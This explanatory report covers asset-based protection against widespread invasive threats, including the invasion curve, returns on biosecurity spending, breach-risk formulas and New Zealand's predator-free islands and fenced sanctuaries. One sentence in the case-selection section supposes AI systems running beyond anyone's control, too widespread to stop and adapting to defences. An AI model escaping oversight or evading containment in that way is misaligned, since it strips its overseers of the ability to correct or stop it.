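# Protecting what matters most after a spreading threat can no longer be contained

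## What asset protection means once a spreading threat cannot be contained

Asset-based protection means managing a widespread threat only where it harms places, populations or functions that people have chosen to defend. The term comes from biosecurity, which is policy on invasive plants, animals and diseases. Managers who adopt it have accepted that the threat is permanent across most of the territory. They use their resources to protect a wildlife reserve, a water supply, a breeding colony or a crop, and don't try to remove the threat elsewhere or stop its spread. People have made similar decisions, under other names, about epidemics and intruders in computer networks.

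### The invasion curve

Biosecurity agencies usually explain the idea with a diagram called the invasion curve. It plots the area a species occupies against the time since it arrived. The line runs almost flat at first, climbs steeply, and levels off once the species has filled the range that suits it. The four-stage version dates from the *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), a policy of the state government of Victoria, Australia. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published an adaptation in *The Invasion Curve* (2023), crediting the Victorian original.

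| Stage | State of the invasion | What managers try to do | Return printed on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Species absent | Keep it out | 1:100 |
| Eradication | A few small, local populations | Remove all of them | 1:25 |
| Containment | Rapid growth, many populations | Hold the main infestation within a boundary and destroy outlying patches | 1:5 to 1:10 |
| Asset-based protection | Widespread and abundant | Reduce harm to chosen assets | 1:1 to 1:5 |

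The smooth S-shape is an assumption. *Managing biological invasions* (Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues, 2021) adapted the Victorian diagram and modelled the cumulative cost of an invasion with the logistic equation, dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K), where C is the cost so far, r its growth rate and K its ceiling. In this model, costs rise fastest when they reach half the ceiling. Only seven genera in the paper's database had cost records complete enough to fit such a curve. The curve is a reasonable guide to which stage a manager faces, but it is a poor tool for forecasting.

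In the first three stages, the work starts from a map of the threat. Containment in particular, as the Victorian Government defines it, requires accurate knowledge of where each infestation ends. At the last stage, a map of the threat is little help because the threat is nearly everywhere, so the manager starts by deciding what must not be lost.

When the aim is to protect a wetland rather than remove a weed, every danger to the wetland matters, including salinity, erosion and the wrong fire regime. An eradication campaign is short and covers a small area, so the Victorian policy allows expensive methods that do serious but temporary damage. Asset protection has no end date and becomes part of a site's routine upkeep, so a poison that is harmless when used once may degrade the site after twenty years.

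A small area can also be at an earlier stage than the region around it. When a species is beyond containment across a state, a well-defended valley that it has not reached is still at the prevention stage. The Victorian policy lists local prevention, local eradication and local containment among the tools of asset protection.

The meaning of "asset protection" varies slightly. Hester and Bland (2024), in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, reserve the term for work on the asset itself, with no attempt to reduce the invader. Their example is the Seychelles black parrot. Extensive rat control had failed to relieve the pressure on the species, so conservationists tried rat-proof nest boxes, and breeding improved. The Victorian sense is wider and includes killing rats around the nest. It is more useful for comparing cases because most defenders both work on the asset and try to reduce the invader.

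### What the returns rest on

A return of 1:100 means that each dollar spent avoids a hundred dollars of damage. The Victorian Government printed the four ratios without a source. The accompanying text refers to analyses of biosecurity programmes in general and cites two pieces of economic work. The first, a model of weeds in the Australian grain industry, found the greatest benefit in attacking highly invasive weeds while their populations were small. The second concerns biological control, the release of a natural enemy such as an insect, which has returned about $23 per dollar against Australian weeds since 1903. That figure fits the curve badly because agencies mostly use biological control on species that are already widespread, where the printed return is 1:5 at best. The Victorian policy has to treat biological control as an exception. The ratios are best read as rough indications,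 and a later plan from the same state, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020-2030*, labels them "indicative only".

Economists at the Australian government's agricultural research bureau looked for firmer evidence on marine pests. In *A Comparison of the Costs and Effectiveness of Prevention, Eradication, Containment*, Arthur, Summerson and Mazur (2015) found little documentation for the common claim that prevention is the better option, apart from one study of zebra mussels in a lake. Their answer depended on how often damaging species arrive and how much each one costs once established, which they could estimate only as between $4 million and $1 billion. Making ships exchange their ballast water costs about $36 million a year. Living with the pests may be cheaper if arrivals are rare and costs are low, but prevention is clearly the better option if arrivals are frequent and costs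 are high.

Even exact ratios would be a bad way to divide a budget, because they are averages and a manager needs to know what the next dollar will do. Kompas, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures*, argue that each small block of money should go wherever it avoids the most loss. They modelled prevention and surveillance for four threats to Australia. Preventing foot-and-mouth disease had an average return of only 1.4 to 1, the lowest of any measure worth funding, yet it received $15.1 million of an ideal budget of $27.4 million. Keeping out the papaya fruit fly returned nearly 18 to 1 and received about $0.75 million. For fire ants and hawkweed, the ideal budget put no money into prevention and funded early detection of infestations instead, which is the reverse of what the curve would suggest.

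Bland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation*, make the same point with three hypothetical projects. Project C costs 1 unit and returns 5, project D costs 2 and returns 7, and project E costs 7 and returns 8. A manager with 3 units who ranks projects by average return funds C and D and gets 12. Spending one unit on each project would return 18, because the first unit returns 6 on D and 7 on E. The general rule is to shift money between projects until the last dollar spent on each returns the same amount. Ranking by average return works only if returns stay constant as spending grows, and in biosecurity they usually fall.

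Neither group modelled asset protection, but the argument still applies. The first fence around the last colony of a species could save far more per dollar than one more container inspection at a busy port, regardless of the average returns for the two stages. And once a particular threat has spread, the 1:100 return on keeping it out is no longer available.

### The parts of a refuge

A refuge is a bounded area or group that managers keep free, or nearly free, of a threat established outside. It has four parts:

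- the asset, which is whatever the managers have chosen to defend;
- the boundary, which may be sea, a fence, a wall or a rule about who comes in;
- the outside pressure, meaning how often the threat arrives at the boundary, which depends on how common it is outside;
- the detection and removal of breaches, a breach being any entry of the threat into the refuge. (Biosecurity managers call it an incursion.)

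One more quantity describes how good the boundary is. The leak rate is the share of arrivals that get through.

The Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, clearly shows all of these. Papaya fruit flies live permanently in the part of Papua New Guinea next to the strait, and they reach its islands on the wind and aboard boats. Kompas and colleagues report at least 373 detections in the strait over ten years, about one every ten days. The asset is fruit growing on the Australian mainland. The strait and its quarantine measures form the boundary, and traps on the islands and the mainland detect flies that cross so that staff can destroy them. Kompas and colleagues judge that the programme had protected Australian growers for more than 18 years while the source population remained in Papua New Guinea.

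A refuge also differs from containment in how its boundary changes as the threat spreads. A containment line surrounds the threat, so it lengthens as the threat spreads. According to Hester and Bland, most containment programmes that relied on physical barriers have failed. The boundary of a refuge stays as long as the manager made it, but the pressure on it grows as the threat fills the land outside.

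Natural boundaries make eradication much easier. Hester and Bland report that 85% of some 1,200 attempts to eradicate mammals from islands succeeded. The Pacific Invasives Initiative, in *Invasive Species Management Options*, advises that eradication is essentially feasible only on islands or behind pest-proof fences, where managers can keep the risk of reinvasion low. They can control pests at almost any other site, but animals keep coming in from the surrounding land, and the benefit disappears when the work stops.

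### Choosing what to defend

Asset protection usually starts with the value of each asset. The Victorian Government ranks assets, including Aboriginal heritage sites, by what they provide to the community, such as food and clean water, flood control, recreation or cultural meaning. The regional strategy also lists human health.

Choosing assets by value alone would direct money to some that cannot be defended. The Victorian procedure therefore also requires checking whether an effective technique exists, what it would cost at the scale of the asset, and whether the benefit exceeds that cost once side effects are included. Threats other than invasive species must be considered too, because keeping foxes out of a marsh achieves little if salt will kill the marsh anyway.

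The best use of a protection budget depends on both an asset's value and how much the money would lower its chance of loss. Suppose one asset is worth 100 and a year's budget would lower its chance of loss from 90% to 85%, an expected saving of 5. A second asset is worth only 20, but the same money would lower its chance of loss from 80% to 20%, an expected saving of 12. The money should go to the second asset, even though the first is worth five times as much.

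The remaining consideration is whether an asset can be replaced, which the Victorian procedure covers only indirectly, through value. A farmer can sow a ruined crop again next year, but nobody can restore a species after its last population has gone. Bland and colleagues point out that even ecosystems that are only damaged may never recover their full function after the pest is removed. An asset that exists in only one place therefore deserves more protection than its yearly benefits suggest. Sometimes the cheapest way to protect it is to establish a second population somewhere else, so that it is no longer irreplaceable.

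### The chance of a breach

How long can a refuge expect to stay clean? A short formula gives a first answer:

**chance of at least one breach in T years = 1 − exp(−outside pressure × leak rate × T)**

Outside pressure is measured in arrivals per year. Multiplying it by the leak rate gives the average number of breaches per year, and multiplying that by T gives the average over the whole period. If breaches occur at random, the chance of having none in that period is exp of minus that average, where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one breach.

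If a threat reaches a refuge 20 times a year and the boundary stops 99% of those arrivals, the refuge will have an average of 0.2 breaches a year, or 2 in ten years. The chance of at least one breach in ten years is then 1 − exp(−2), or 86%.

Halving the outside pressure lowers the ten-year risk of a lasting breach from 86% to 63%, while cutting the leak rate to 0.1% instead lowers it to 18%. To hold the risk at 10%, the boundary could let through only about one arrival in 1,900. Few physical barriers are likely to manage that for long, so a refuge also needs a way to respond to breaches. If staff find and remove nine in ten breaches before the threat establishes itself, the risk in the original example falls to 18%, the same as with a boundary ten times tighter.

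That gain depends on removal being possible. Arthur and colleagues assume that attempts to eradicate a marine pest succeed only 5% to 20% of the time. At those rates, the chance of a lasting breach in the example would still be at least 80%. The risk also depends on how often pests arrive. They put incursions at 0.04 to 1.5 a year without ballast water exchange, and assume that exchange cuts this by 80% to 90%. After a 90% cut, the chance of at least one incursion in ten years would still be 78% at the high rate, compared with 4% at the low rate.

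The formula assumes independent arrivals, a constant arrival rate and a constant leak rate. Real arrivals often break these assumptions. Animals breed in seasons, storms bring down fences, and a population outside may boom. Suppose the 20 yearly arrivals come as four groups of five, and each group gets in or stays out together. The ten-year chance of a breach drops to 33%, but each breach now brings in five animals at once, which gives a new population a much better start. An opponent that watches the boundary for weak points breaks the assumptions more thoroughly, because the leak rate rises as the opponent learns.

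### Why these cases

The cases that follow were chosen because they test the four parts in different ways. New Zealand's predator-free islands are bounded by the sea, while its fenced sanctuaries must keep out predators that live just outside the fence. Insurance populations of Tasmanian devils and frogs are kept away from the disease entirely. In the COVID-19 pandemic the assets were people, who needed carers and company from outside, so nobody could simply seal the boundary. Computer networks face intruders who study the defence and change their methods. AI systems running outside anyone's control, in too many places to find and stop, might do the same. Experience with such systems is limited, and most of the evidence on how refuges hold or fail comes from the older cases.

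## New Zealand's predator-free islands

New Zealand has no native land mammals apart from bats, and its birds and reptiles evolved among predators that hunted by sight. Freezing and camouflage protected them from those predators but fail against a mammal that follows a scent. Many of the birds had also lost the ability to fly. People later brought in rats and Australian possums, and settlers released stoats, small relatives of the weasel, to control rabbits. All of them spread across the mainland, where nobody has yet found a way to remove them completely.

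### Why the refuges are islands

Traps and poison kill most of the predators in a forest but rarely all of them. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 National Action Plan 2026–2030* lists the slow and costly hunt for the survivors as one of several obstacles to clearing the mainland. No available poison targets only carnivores such as stoats. Clearing farms and towns costs too much because crews must work around people, pets and livestock. Animals also walk back into any cleared block that has no fence. Most of these problems do not arise on uninhabited islands.

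The idea of using islands as bird refuges is older than the methods now used to protect them. Sexton recounts in *A remote island in New Zealand was supposed to be a safe haven for wildlife* that the conservationist Thomas Potts proposed Resolution Island, off the southwest coast, as a refuge in 1872. It became a reserve in 1891, and its caretaker, Richard Henry, moved more than 700 birds there, but stoats later swam to the island.

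Even in the 1970s ecologists were unsure how much harm the predators did. Many native birds live for decades, so a forest could seem to have plenty of birds while predators ate most of the young. Predator Free NZ's *Ecosanctuaries in the spotlight*, a summary of a 2019 review of 84 sanctuaries, dates the change in view to the 1980s, when managers cleared islands of predators and moved threatened species onto them. By then the tīeke (a forest bird also called the saddleback) and the tuatara (a lizard-like reptile) survived only on offshore islands. Kiwi can persist among a few predators, but according to the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), the tīeke, the kākāpō (a large flightless parrot) and many seabirds need places with none. Reducing predator numbers on the mainland therefore does not save these species.

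The Department of Conservation's *Eradicating predators from islands* counts more than 110 predator-free islands, starting with Maria Island in 1960. According to Predator Free NZ, eradications have raised the share of offshore island area without pest mammals from 0.5% to 10%. The total area is still small. The Department's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals* estimates that clearing Auckland Island, which covers 46,000 hectares in the subantarctic, would more than double the current pest-free island area. The existing predator-free islands must therefore cover less than 46,000 hectares in total, which is under 0.2% of the country.

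### Swimming distance and outside pressure

An island has no barrier at the shore, so almost any rat that swims to the beach gets into the refuge. Safety depends on how many predators arrive and how quickly staff remove them.

A strait keeps out some predators better than others. Norway rats are the best swimmers among the rats, able to cross 1.5 kilometres of water, and account for most known rat breaches of New Zealand's islands. Ship rats have probably crossed about 500 metres in calm conditions, but most seem to arrive on boats. Stoats both swim and arrive on boats. *Department of Conservation spent nearly $500,000 to kill one stoat in Fiordland* (James, 2024) reports that in 2021 they breached Rangitoto and Motutapu, two joined islands near Auckland, four times within a year. Possums seem to arrive least often. *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (Department of Conservation,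 2026) reports that on the Russell Peninsula in the far north, where a community project has removed both rats and possums, only rats still turn up, by boat or by swimming. Pigs and mice can swim too, and could reach Adams Island, which has never had pests, from Auckland Island.

The number of predators reaching an island also changes from year to year. Ulva Island is 780 metres from Rakiura (Stewart Island), and one or two rats usually reach it each year. According to the Department of Conservation's *Bid to regain pest free island for nature* (2023), rat numbers on Rakiura jumped after its forests fruited and seeded heavily in 2021 and 2022. More rats swam to Ulva, and several got past the traps and bred.

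Russell, Clout and Towns (2007), in *Early Detection and Eradication of Invading Rats*, concluded that managers can keep an island free of rats if only a few arrive each year. On islands very close to a source population, rats eventually arrive faster than any defence can stop them, and managers have to settle for permanent control.

### Clearing an island and keeping it clear

To clear an island, staff must put every pest at risk, since a few survivors can rebuild the population. They usually spread poison bait from the air. The bait for rats often contains brodifacoum, which acts slowly. Before the 2023 operation on Ulva, a department manager told The Southland App that a rat can eat the bait over several days without feeling ill, so it doesn't learn to avoid it. He expected the poison to affect some weka and robins too, but thought both species would recover quickly once they could breed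 without rats.

Quarantine then reduces arrivals by boat. On Taumaka, a recently cleared island off South Westland, every visitor must pass through a new facility where staff sterilise footwear and check belongings. The rule covers the department's own staff and the island's trustees, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Biosecurity measures for South Westland safe haven*. At the national border, Russell and colleagues report, New Zealand inspectors found rats or signs of them in only 0.3% of the international vessels they checked in 2006–07. But a ship that has cleared the border can still pick up rats in a mainland port and carry them to an island without another inspection.

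Permanent devices help detect predators that still reach the islands. The Otago Daily Times' *Doc responding after rat found in sanctuary, it says* reports that after the 2023 operation, the department installed a network of baited trail cameras on Ulva, more than doubled the number of traps, and placed bait stations every 100 metres.

Russell and colleagues think the response to a detection has to begin at once and match the intensity of an eradication campaign, so managers need to plan it in advance. The Department of Conservation's *Rat detections on predator free island highlights importance of biosecurity network* (2026) describes a recent example on Ulva. Staff found a dead rat in a trap in January 2026, searched for two months with cameras and a dog, found nothing more and ended the response in early March. On 13 March, a camera with image-recognition software photographed another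 rat. Staff opened the bait stations, began checking every trap weekly, and had trapped two rats by 2 April. Under the old system, a new arrival could go unnoticed for four weeks.

Confirming that an island is free of rats takes more work than catching one. After one earlier breach of Ulva, Department of Conservation staff looked through more than 225,000 camera images and checked traps more than 2,750 times to confirm that no rats remained.

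### The single-rat release experiment

In November 2004 James Russell, then a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, and his colleagues tested how hard it is to catch one rat on an otherwise rat-free island. They published the result in *Nature* in 2005 as *Intercepting the first rat ashore*. They ran the experiment on the Noises, a group of small islands near Auckland that Norway rats had reinvaded six times between 1981 and 2002, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

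According to the paper's *Supplementary Methods*, the team caught a wild adult male rat on another island, where rats were plentiful, took DNA from its tail and fitted it with a radio collar. Two days later, they released it on Motuhoropapa, which covers 9.5 hectares. Live Science's *World's Most Elusive Rat Dead After 18-Week Chase* reports that the rat wandered the whole island for about four weeks before settling into a home range.

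The team then laid a grid of 15 stations, 25 metres apart, across half a hectare of that range. Each station followed the best available practice, with a snap trap, a wax tag to record gnawing and a tunnel with an inked card to record footprints. The researchers tracked the rat by radio from sunset to midnight every evening and confirmed that it stayed close to the grid. For the last three of the eight nights, they also set five traps baited with salmon and salami around its den. They neither caught nor detected the rat on any of the eight nights, and trained dogs failed too.

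Ten weeks after the release, the team lost the radio signal. Rat droppings then appeared on Otata, an island about 400 metres away, and their DNA matched the tail sample. The crossing was the longest open-sea swim by a rat recorded at that time. On Otata the researchers put out fresh tracking cards, smeared peanut butter on trees at 20 sites, hid six traps under leaf litter, laid poison blocks and brought back the dogs. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught the rat 18 weeks after its release.

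For most of that time the researchers knew where the rat was, and their devices stood within its home range, but the rat didn't enter them. Russell and colleagues later argued that methods that work on a dense population may fail on a lone invader. A dense grid of new objects can make a rat wary. A lone rat also roams widely, so getting it to enter a device is harder than getting it to pass one.

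One rat is a small sample, and this one had already been caught in a live trap, which may have made it more cautious than most. The team therefore released more single rats on other islands. Permanent networks with several types of device caught them most reliably, and networks that covered the whole island intercepted close to 100% of them. Some rats still took more than two weeks to catch, and a few on larger islands escaped detection for many months.

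A rat that survives an eradication is as hard to find as one that has just arrived, so a survey that finds no rats is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that one rat remains, and a survey would find it half the time. After one survey finds nothing, the chance that a rat remains is 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or 11%. After three it is 3%, but only if the surveys are independent. A rat that ignores peanut butter this week will probably ignore it next week, so repeating the same method adds little evidence compared with trying a different one.

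### Recent breaches

In 2024 a lone Norway rat reached Motutapu, an island that holds part of the national population of about 250 shore plovers. For months it ignored every trap and lure, including peanut butter, bedding used by other rats, and recordings of other rats. Staff used about 50 cameras to work out that it was alone, and found it was travelling 5.8 kilometres from its suspected nest, much further than they had expected. They used the footage to decide where to lay toxic bait, which the rat ate in August. The response took five months, according to the Department of Conservation's *Auckland's Motutapu pest free once again* (2024).

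The best-documented cost of removing a predator comes from Chalky Island in Fiordland, where kākāpō live and which had been predator-free since 1999. In August 2022 staff identified a male stoat there that could have killed kākāpō chicks. The department took eight months to catch it and spent NZ$483,260 on staff, dog handlers, helicopters and boats. It then spent just over $210,000 on surveillance and on confirming that the island was clear, bringing the total to about $693,000 for one animal. Russell told James that the isolation that protects the birds also makes such operations expensive.

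Scotland has faced similar costs. The Orcadian's *Fourth stoat on the loose in Rousay after third predator caught* reports that a project on Rousay, in Orkney, spent £150,000 over six months on catching one stoat in 2026 and then found three more.

Ulva has the longest record of breaches. Rats have reinvaded it more than 20 times since 1997, according to the Department of Conservation, and staff stopped most of these incursions. Rats established breeding populations after breaches in 2010 and 2022, and each time the department had to clear the island again. About one breach in ten therefore led to a breeding population, or two in roughly 26 years. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is a little over half. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the new cameras and traps should lower the risk.

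### Room, inbreeding and disease

Even a perfectly defended island can hold only a limited number of animals. Lynch (2026) reports in *Kākāpō population reaches 325 after record breeding season* that the kākāpō population reached 325 on 1 September 2026, after a breeding season that added 90 chicks. That is the highest number since intensive recovery work began, and it makes the shortage of space worse. In its action plan, the department acknowledges that some of the rarest species can live only on islands and that there isn't enough habitat for them.

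Small populations also lose genetic variation. By the standard approximation, they lose 1/(2N) of it per generation, where N is the effective number of breeding animals. N is usually well below the head count because some animals leave many more offspring than others. An island with an effective population of 25 loses 2% per generation, or about 18% over ten. Moving a few animals between islands slows the loss, but each transfer can spread disease. Animals crowded onto a small island can easily infect each other, and people can bring a fungus ashore on their boots even where the strait is too wide for predators to cross. The Taumaka facility was designed to stop disease-causing organisms as well as rats and weeds.

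More room would help with all three problems. Rakiura covers 186,000 hectares, and the department hopes to clear it of predators and return kākāpō there. Clearing it would also remove the source of Ulva's rats.

### Predator Free 2050

In 2016 the government adopted the larger aim of eradicating rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the whole country by 2050. If the programme, Predator Free 2050, succeeds, native species will no longer need refuges from these predators.

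Mainland conservation drew heavily on the islands for both methods and animals. By 2007, managers had developed baiting, detection and breach response on islands of up to 11,330 hectares. Tīeke and tuatara returned from islands to the mainland once fenced sanctuaries could receive them, and the Department of Conservation has used Adele Island as a nursery for kiwi chicks.

The 2026 strategy distinguishes eradication, where predators are gone and cannot return, from elimination, where staff clear a large unfenced area of the mainland and remove incoming predators before they breed. The cleared area is a refuge with a land boundary, and larger areas are cheaper to defend per hectare because a block with 100 times the area has only about ten times the boundary.

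By the end of 2025 the programme had met two of the seven goals it had set for that year. Managers were suppressing predators over more than 2.5 million hectares, well beyond the target, and had shown they could clear them from farmland. They had not cleared predators from all the uninhabited offshore islands or from a whole city, and no one had developed a breakthrough technique. In South Westland, early assessments indicated that a project had cleared predators from at least 20,000 hectares without fences, but independent checks were still under way.

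The government also told PF2050 Limited, the state company that had funded large projects, to close by 30 November 2025 and hand its contracts to the department, according to PF2050 Limited's *Statement of Performance Expectations for Financial Year 2025/26*. The new strategy, which followed in March 2026, added feral cats to the target list and made better tools the priority until 2030. According to the accompanying action plan, nobody yet knows an achievable path to national eradication, and only 20% of New Zealanders are confident it can be done.

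Local progress continued through 2026. The New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) lists $5.5 million for Wellington, $10 million for Auckland and $3.9 million for Otago, where a project has already removed possums from the Otago Peninsula. Predator Free Wellington estimates that its first phase returned $1.29 per dollar and its second $2.49, both within the range that the invasion curve gives for asset protection. By November, Russell was close to becoming the first pest-free town on the mainland. About 98% of landowners on its peninsula supported the project, which allowed it to set 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations and clear about 1,000 hectares of rats and 2,000 of possums.

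Meanwhile, the older work of suppressing predators was growing. Beech forests across the South Island seeded heavily in 2026, which feeds rats, and the rats in turn feed stoats. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) announced $14.1 million for extra poisoning and trapping, part of the department's largest control programme yet, which covers a million hectares. The strategy's timeline requires eliminating mammalian pests from at least 5 million hectares of backcountry by 2040. The South Westland block would make up 0.4% of that area if the checks confirm elimination there.

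## New Zealand's fenced sanctuaries

New Zealand has few islands left that are big enough to be worth clearing of predators and far enough offshore to stay clear. *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand's biodiversity* (Innes, Lee and colleagues, 2012) gives this as one reason conservationists now build refuges behind predator-proof fences on the mainland. Community groups lead nearly all of these projects. Rats, stoats and possums live just outside the fences all year, so pressure from reinvading predators is far higher than on most islands, and a falling tree can open a hole overnight.

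### How the fence works

Many early fences relied on electric wires, which good climbers learned to cross. Day and MacGibbon (2007), in *Multiple-Species Exclusion Fencing and Technology for Mainland Sites*, put wild-caught animals in small enclosures and filmed their attempts to escape. An electric fence held only one of 13 cats and about half of the possums. One possum got over after 42 shocks, and three of four stoats ran through the wires between pulses.

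Day and MacGibbon worked for Xcluder, which sells fences, and based its later fence design on the physical limits of the most capable animals. A young mouse squeezed through a gap 7.1 mm wide, so no gap in the fence, including in the mesh, may exceed 6 mm. Cats can jump 1.8 metres, so the fence is 2 metres high. Most of these animals can climb mesh, so a smooth steel hood at the top juts out 33 cm, too far for a cat to reach around.

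A skirt of mesh extends at least 30 cm outwards from the base of the fence, lying flat under a thin layer of soil. Animals dig where the fence meets the ground, hit the skirt and try again further along. Rabbits can tunnel under mesh buried a metre deep, but in three weeks none found the outer edge of the skirt. In the final tests, the fence contained all 167 mice, 87 ship rats and 58 cats, although the researchers tested it with only two stoats.

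People, vehicles and streams still have to get through the fence. Sanctuaries use gates with two sets of doors, and special gates where streams cross it. Alarms alert staff when someone leaves a gate open or a tree hits the fence.

A ring fence encloses the whole site, while a peninsula fence runs from coast to coast across a neck of land and relies on the sea for the rest of the boundary. A peninsula fence is much cheaper but has two open ends. At Tāwharanui, north of Auckland, low tide exposes up to 60 metres of beach beyond each end. Managers curled each end into a spiral that turns animals back, and they trap and poison predators on the outer side. They decided against extending the fence into the surf because storms would batter it and it would block a public beach.

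### How predators get in

Day and MacGibbon followed 18 sites with the company's fences and recorded breaches at nine. They traced every breach to a known weakness: an open gate, a fallen tree, erosion under the fence, an open end on a beach, or a vehicle or platform left close enough for an animal to jump from. Eight of the ten fences longer than a kilometre were breached at least once, compared with one of the eight shorter ones.

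A fence company has an interest in blaming trees and gates, rather than its design, when pests get in. Innes and colleagues, most of whom had no such interest, also thought the record of ring fences was excellent for every pest except mice. They knew of no possum that had entered a ring-fenced sanctuary unless someone let it in, and they described stoats as very rare intruders and ship rats as infrequent ones. Their account of possums is slightly too generous, because Day and MacGibbon list possums inside two ring-fenced sites, Warrenheip and Macraes Flat, after gate or erosion problems.

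Pest mammals quickly find holes in a sanctuary fence. Connolly (2008), in *The Potential for Re-Invasion by Mammalian Pests at Maungatautari Ecological Island*, simulated tree falls and flood damage along the fence of a large reserve in the Waikato region and filmed the animals that came. Within 24 hours, animals had found 95% of the simulated holes in summer and 92.5% in winter, though not all of them went through. Rodents were the most likely to enter. Stoats and their relatives seldom appeared, but almost always went in when they did.

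In *Estimating the potential for reinvasion by mammalian pests through pest-exclusion fencing*, Connolly, Day and King (2009) estimated that the chance of an animal finding and using a hole in a fence within a day was 99% in summer and 85% in winter. The NZ Herald later printed the 99% figure without mentioning the season.

Almost no animals get through a fence while the mesh is sound, but nearly all that find a hole do. The risk therefore depends on how many holes appear and how long each stays open. If animals found holes at a steady rate, a hole with a 95% chance of being found within 24 hours would have a 78% chance of being found within 12 hours and a 31% chance within three. More than 95% of the animals Connolly filmed, excluding rabbits and hares, came at night, so repairing a hole before dusk reduces the risk more than these figures suggest.

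The record at Maungatautari, where Connolly worked, fits this pattern. Over three years the fence failed at least 12 times, through ten tree falls, a vehicle gate left open and a water gate that jammed. Three of those failures let in an animal, a rat twice and a mouse once, and staff removed all three. In each of these cases, 6 to 24 hours passed before staff could repair the fence. When the alarm system was running, staff responded in under three hours and detected no intruders. Most of the fence had stood for only about six months by the end of that period, so the finished fence probably fails more than four times a year.

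Tāwharanui has had more breaches, and in one of them the intruders quickly began to breed. Staff there check for predators every month, and they often first learn of an intruder when they find it dead in a trap. In December 2007 they found ship rats in three separate places. At two of them the signs stopped after another month of trapping, but at the third they caught juveniles, which meant the rats were breeding. Staff had to expand the search to about 240 hectares, nearly half the sanctuary, before they removed the last rats. They treat a response as finished only after at least a month without new signs.

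### Mice at Zealandia and Maungatautari

Zealandia occupies a valley about three kilometres from the centre of Wellington. According to Predator Free NZ's *Fenced sanctuaries*, testing of fence designs began there in 1994, and an 8.6 km ring fence was in place by 1999. Within a year, staff had used bait and traps to remove every species of introduced mammal from the valley, including rats, stoats, possums, cats and deer.

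Mice returned to the sanctuary. Its fence used woven mesh, and Day and MacGibbon report that the gaps did not reliably stay below 6 mm, so their company chose welded mesh, which holds its shape better. The rest of the fence has worn well. Its designers expected it to last 25 years, an age it reached in 2024, and Predator Free NZ thinks such fences can last significantly longer. Staff inspect the whole length every year and dig up parts of the skirt to check for rust.

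Maungatautari is an old, forested volcano. Its trust first fenced two trial enclosures of 35 and 65 hectares and cleared them of all mammals. In 2006 it completed a 47 km fence around about 3,400 hectares. Mice got back into the main reserve and multiplied, especially after managers stopped controlling them in February 2012. The two enclosures, each with its own fence inside the larger one, have stayed largely free of mice. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Creating pest-free sanctuaries for New Zealand* describes the reserve in 2019 as clear of all pest mammals except mice.

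Rotokare, in Taranaki, is one of very few sanctuaries that have removed their mice and kept them out. Elsewhere, mice eat insects and other invertebrates, and they have fewer competitors and predators once the rats and stoats are gone. A refuge can still be worth having when one threat remains inside it. Innes and colleagues report that counts of adult tree wētā, a large native insect, rose twelvefold at Maungatautari after mammals were removed, although those counts were made before mouse control ended.

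Maungatautari may also take some of the kākāpō that are running out of space on islands. Their return is central to the reserve's restoration plan for 2019–29. However, kākāpō climb well and could escape, because the fence only stops animals from climbing in.

### Why size matters

For sites of the same shape, fence length grows with the square root of area:

**fence length = k × √area**

For a circle k is about 3.5, for a square it is 4, and for an irregular site it is higher. A site of the same shape but four times as large needs twice as much fence, so each hectare costs half as much to enclose. *Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand's terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?* (Scofield, Cullen and Wang, 2011) lists the lengths, areas and building costs of the country's fences. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those figures.

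| Site | Type | Fence | Area | Fence per hectare | Building cost per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrenheip | Ring | 2.4 km | 16 ha | 150 m | NZ$37,500 |
| Zealandia | Ring | 8.6 km | 252 ha | 34 m | NZ$8,700 |
| Maungatautari | Ring | 47 km | 3,363 ha | 14 m | NZ$4,200 |
| Tāwharanui | Peninsula | 2.5 km | 588 ha | 4 m | NZ$1,000 |

The length of fence a sanctuary needs also depends on its shape and whether it has a coast. A circle with the same area as Maungatautari would need 21 km of fence, less than half of what the trust built. Tāwharanui would need at least 8.6 km if it had no coast.

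Quadrupling a site's area while keeping its shape only doubles the length of its fence, so each hectare costs half as much to fence. But if holes appear at a constant rate per kilometre, the larger site also has twice as many holes, and an animal that gets through any of them can reach the whole site. Internal fences limit this exposure, as the two mouse-free enclosures at Maungatautari show, but they add back some of the cost saved.

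### Fence or traps?

A manager could also leave the site open and trap the predators. In *Pest fencing or pest trapping*, Norbury, Hutcheon and colleagues (2014) used data from two large government programmes to compare the options over 50 years. They discounted future costs, counting a dollar spent decades from now as less than a dollar spent today. They then adjusted each option's cost for its efficacy, scored from 0 to 1 by how much it reduces predator numbers.

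| Option | Assumed efficacy | Most cost-effective for |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion fence | 1.0 | Below about 1 hectare |
| Leaky fence | 0.9 | 1 to 219 hectares |
| Trapping without a fence | 0.6 | Above 219 hectares |

A leaky fence is a cheaper design, and its builders expect some pests to cross it. By this measure, Zealandia, at 252 hectares, is slightly too large for any fence, and Maungatautari is about 15 times too large.

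Trapping does badly on small sites because predators walk in from the surrounding land, which must be trapped too. The model therefore includes a belt 1,500 metres wide around the reserve, with one trap per five hectares. Assuming a circular reserve and the same trap density throughout, protecting one hectare takes about 150 traps spread over about 760 hectares. The trapped area is about eight times the size of a 219-hectare reserve, but only about twice the size of a reserve as large as Maungatautari.

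The result therefore depends heavily on the cost of the buffer. Norbury and colleagues assumed that each trap costs $300 a year to maintain. If long-life lures cut that to $100, or if a 500-metre buffer is enough, trapping becomes the best option for reserves larger than only 11 to 15 hectares. Either change cuts the cost of maintaining the traps around a circular 219-hectare reserve by about two-thirds.

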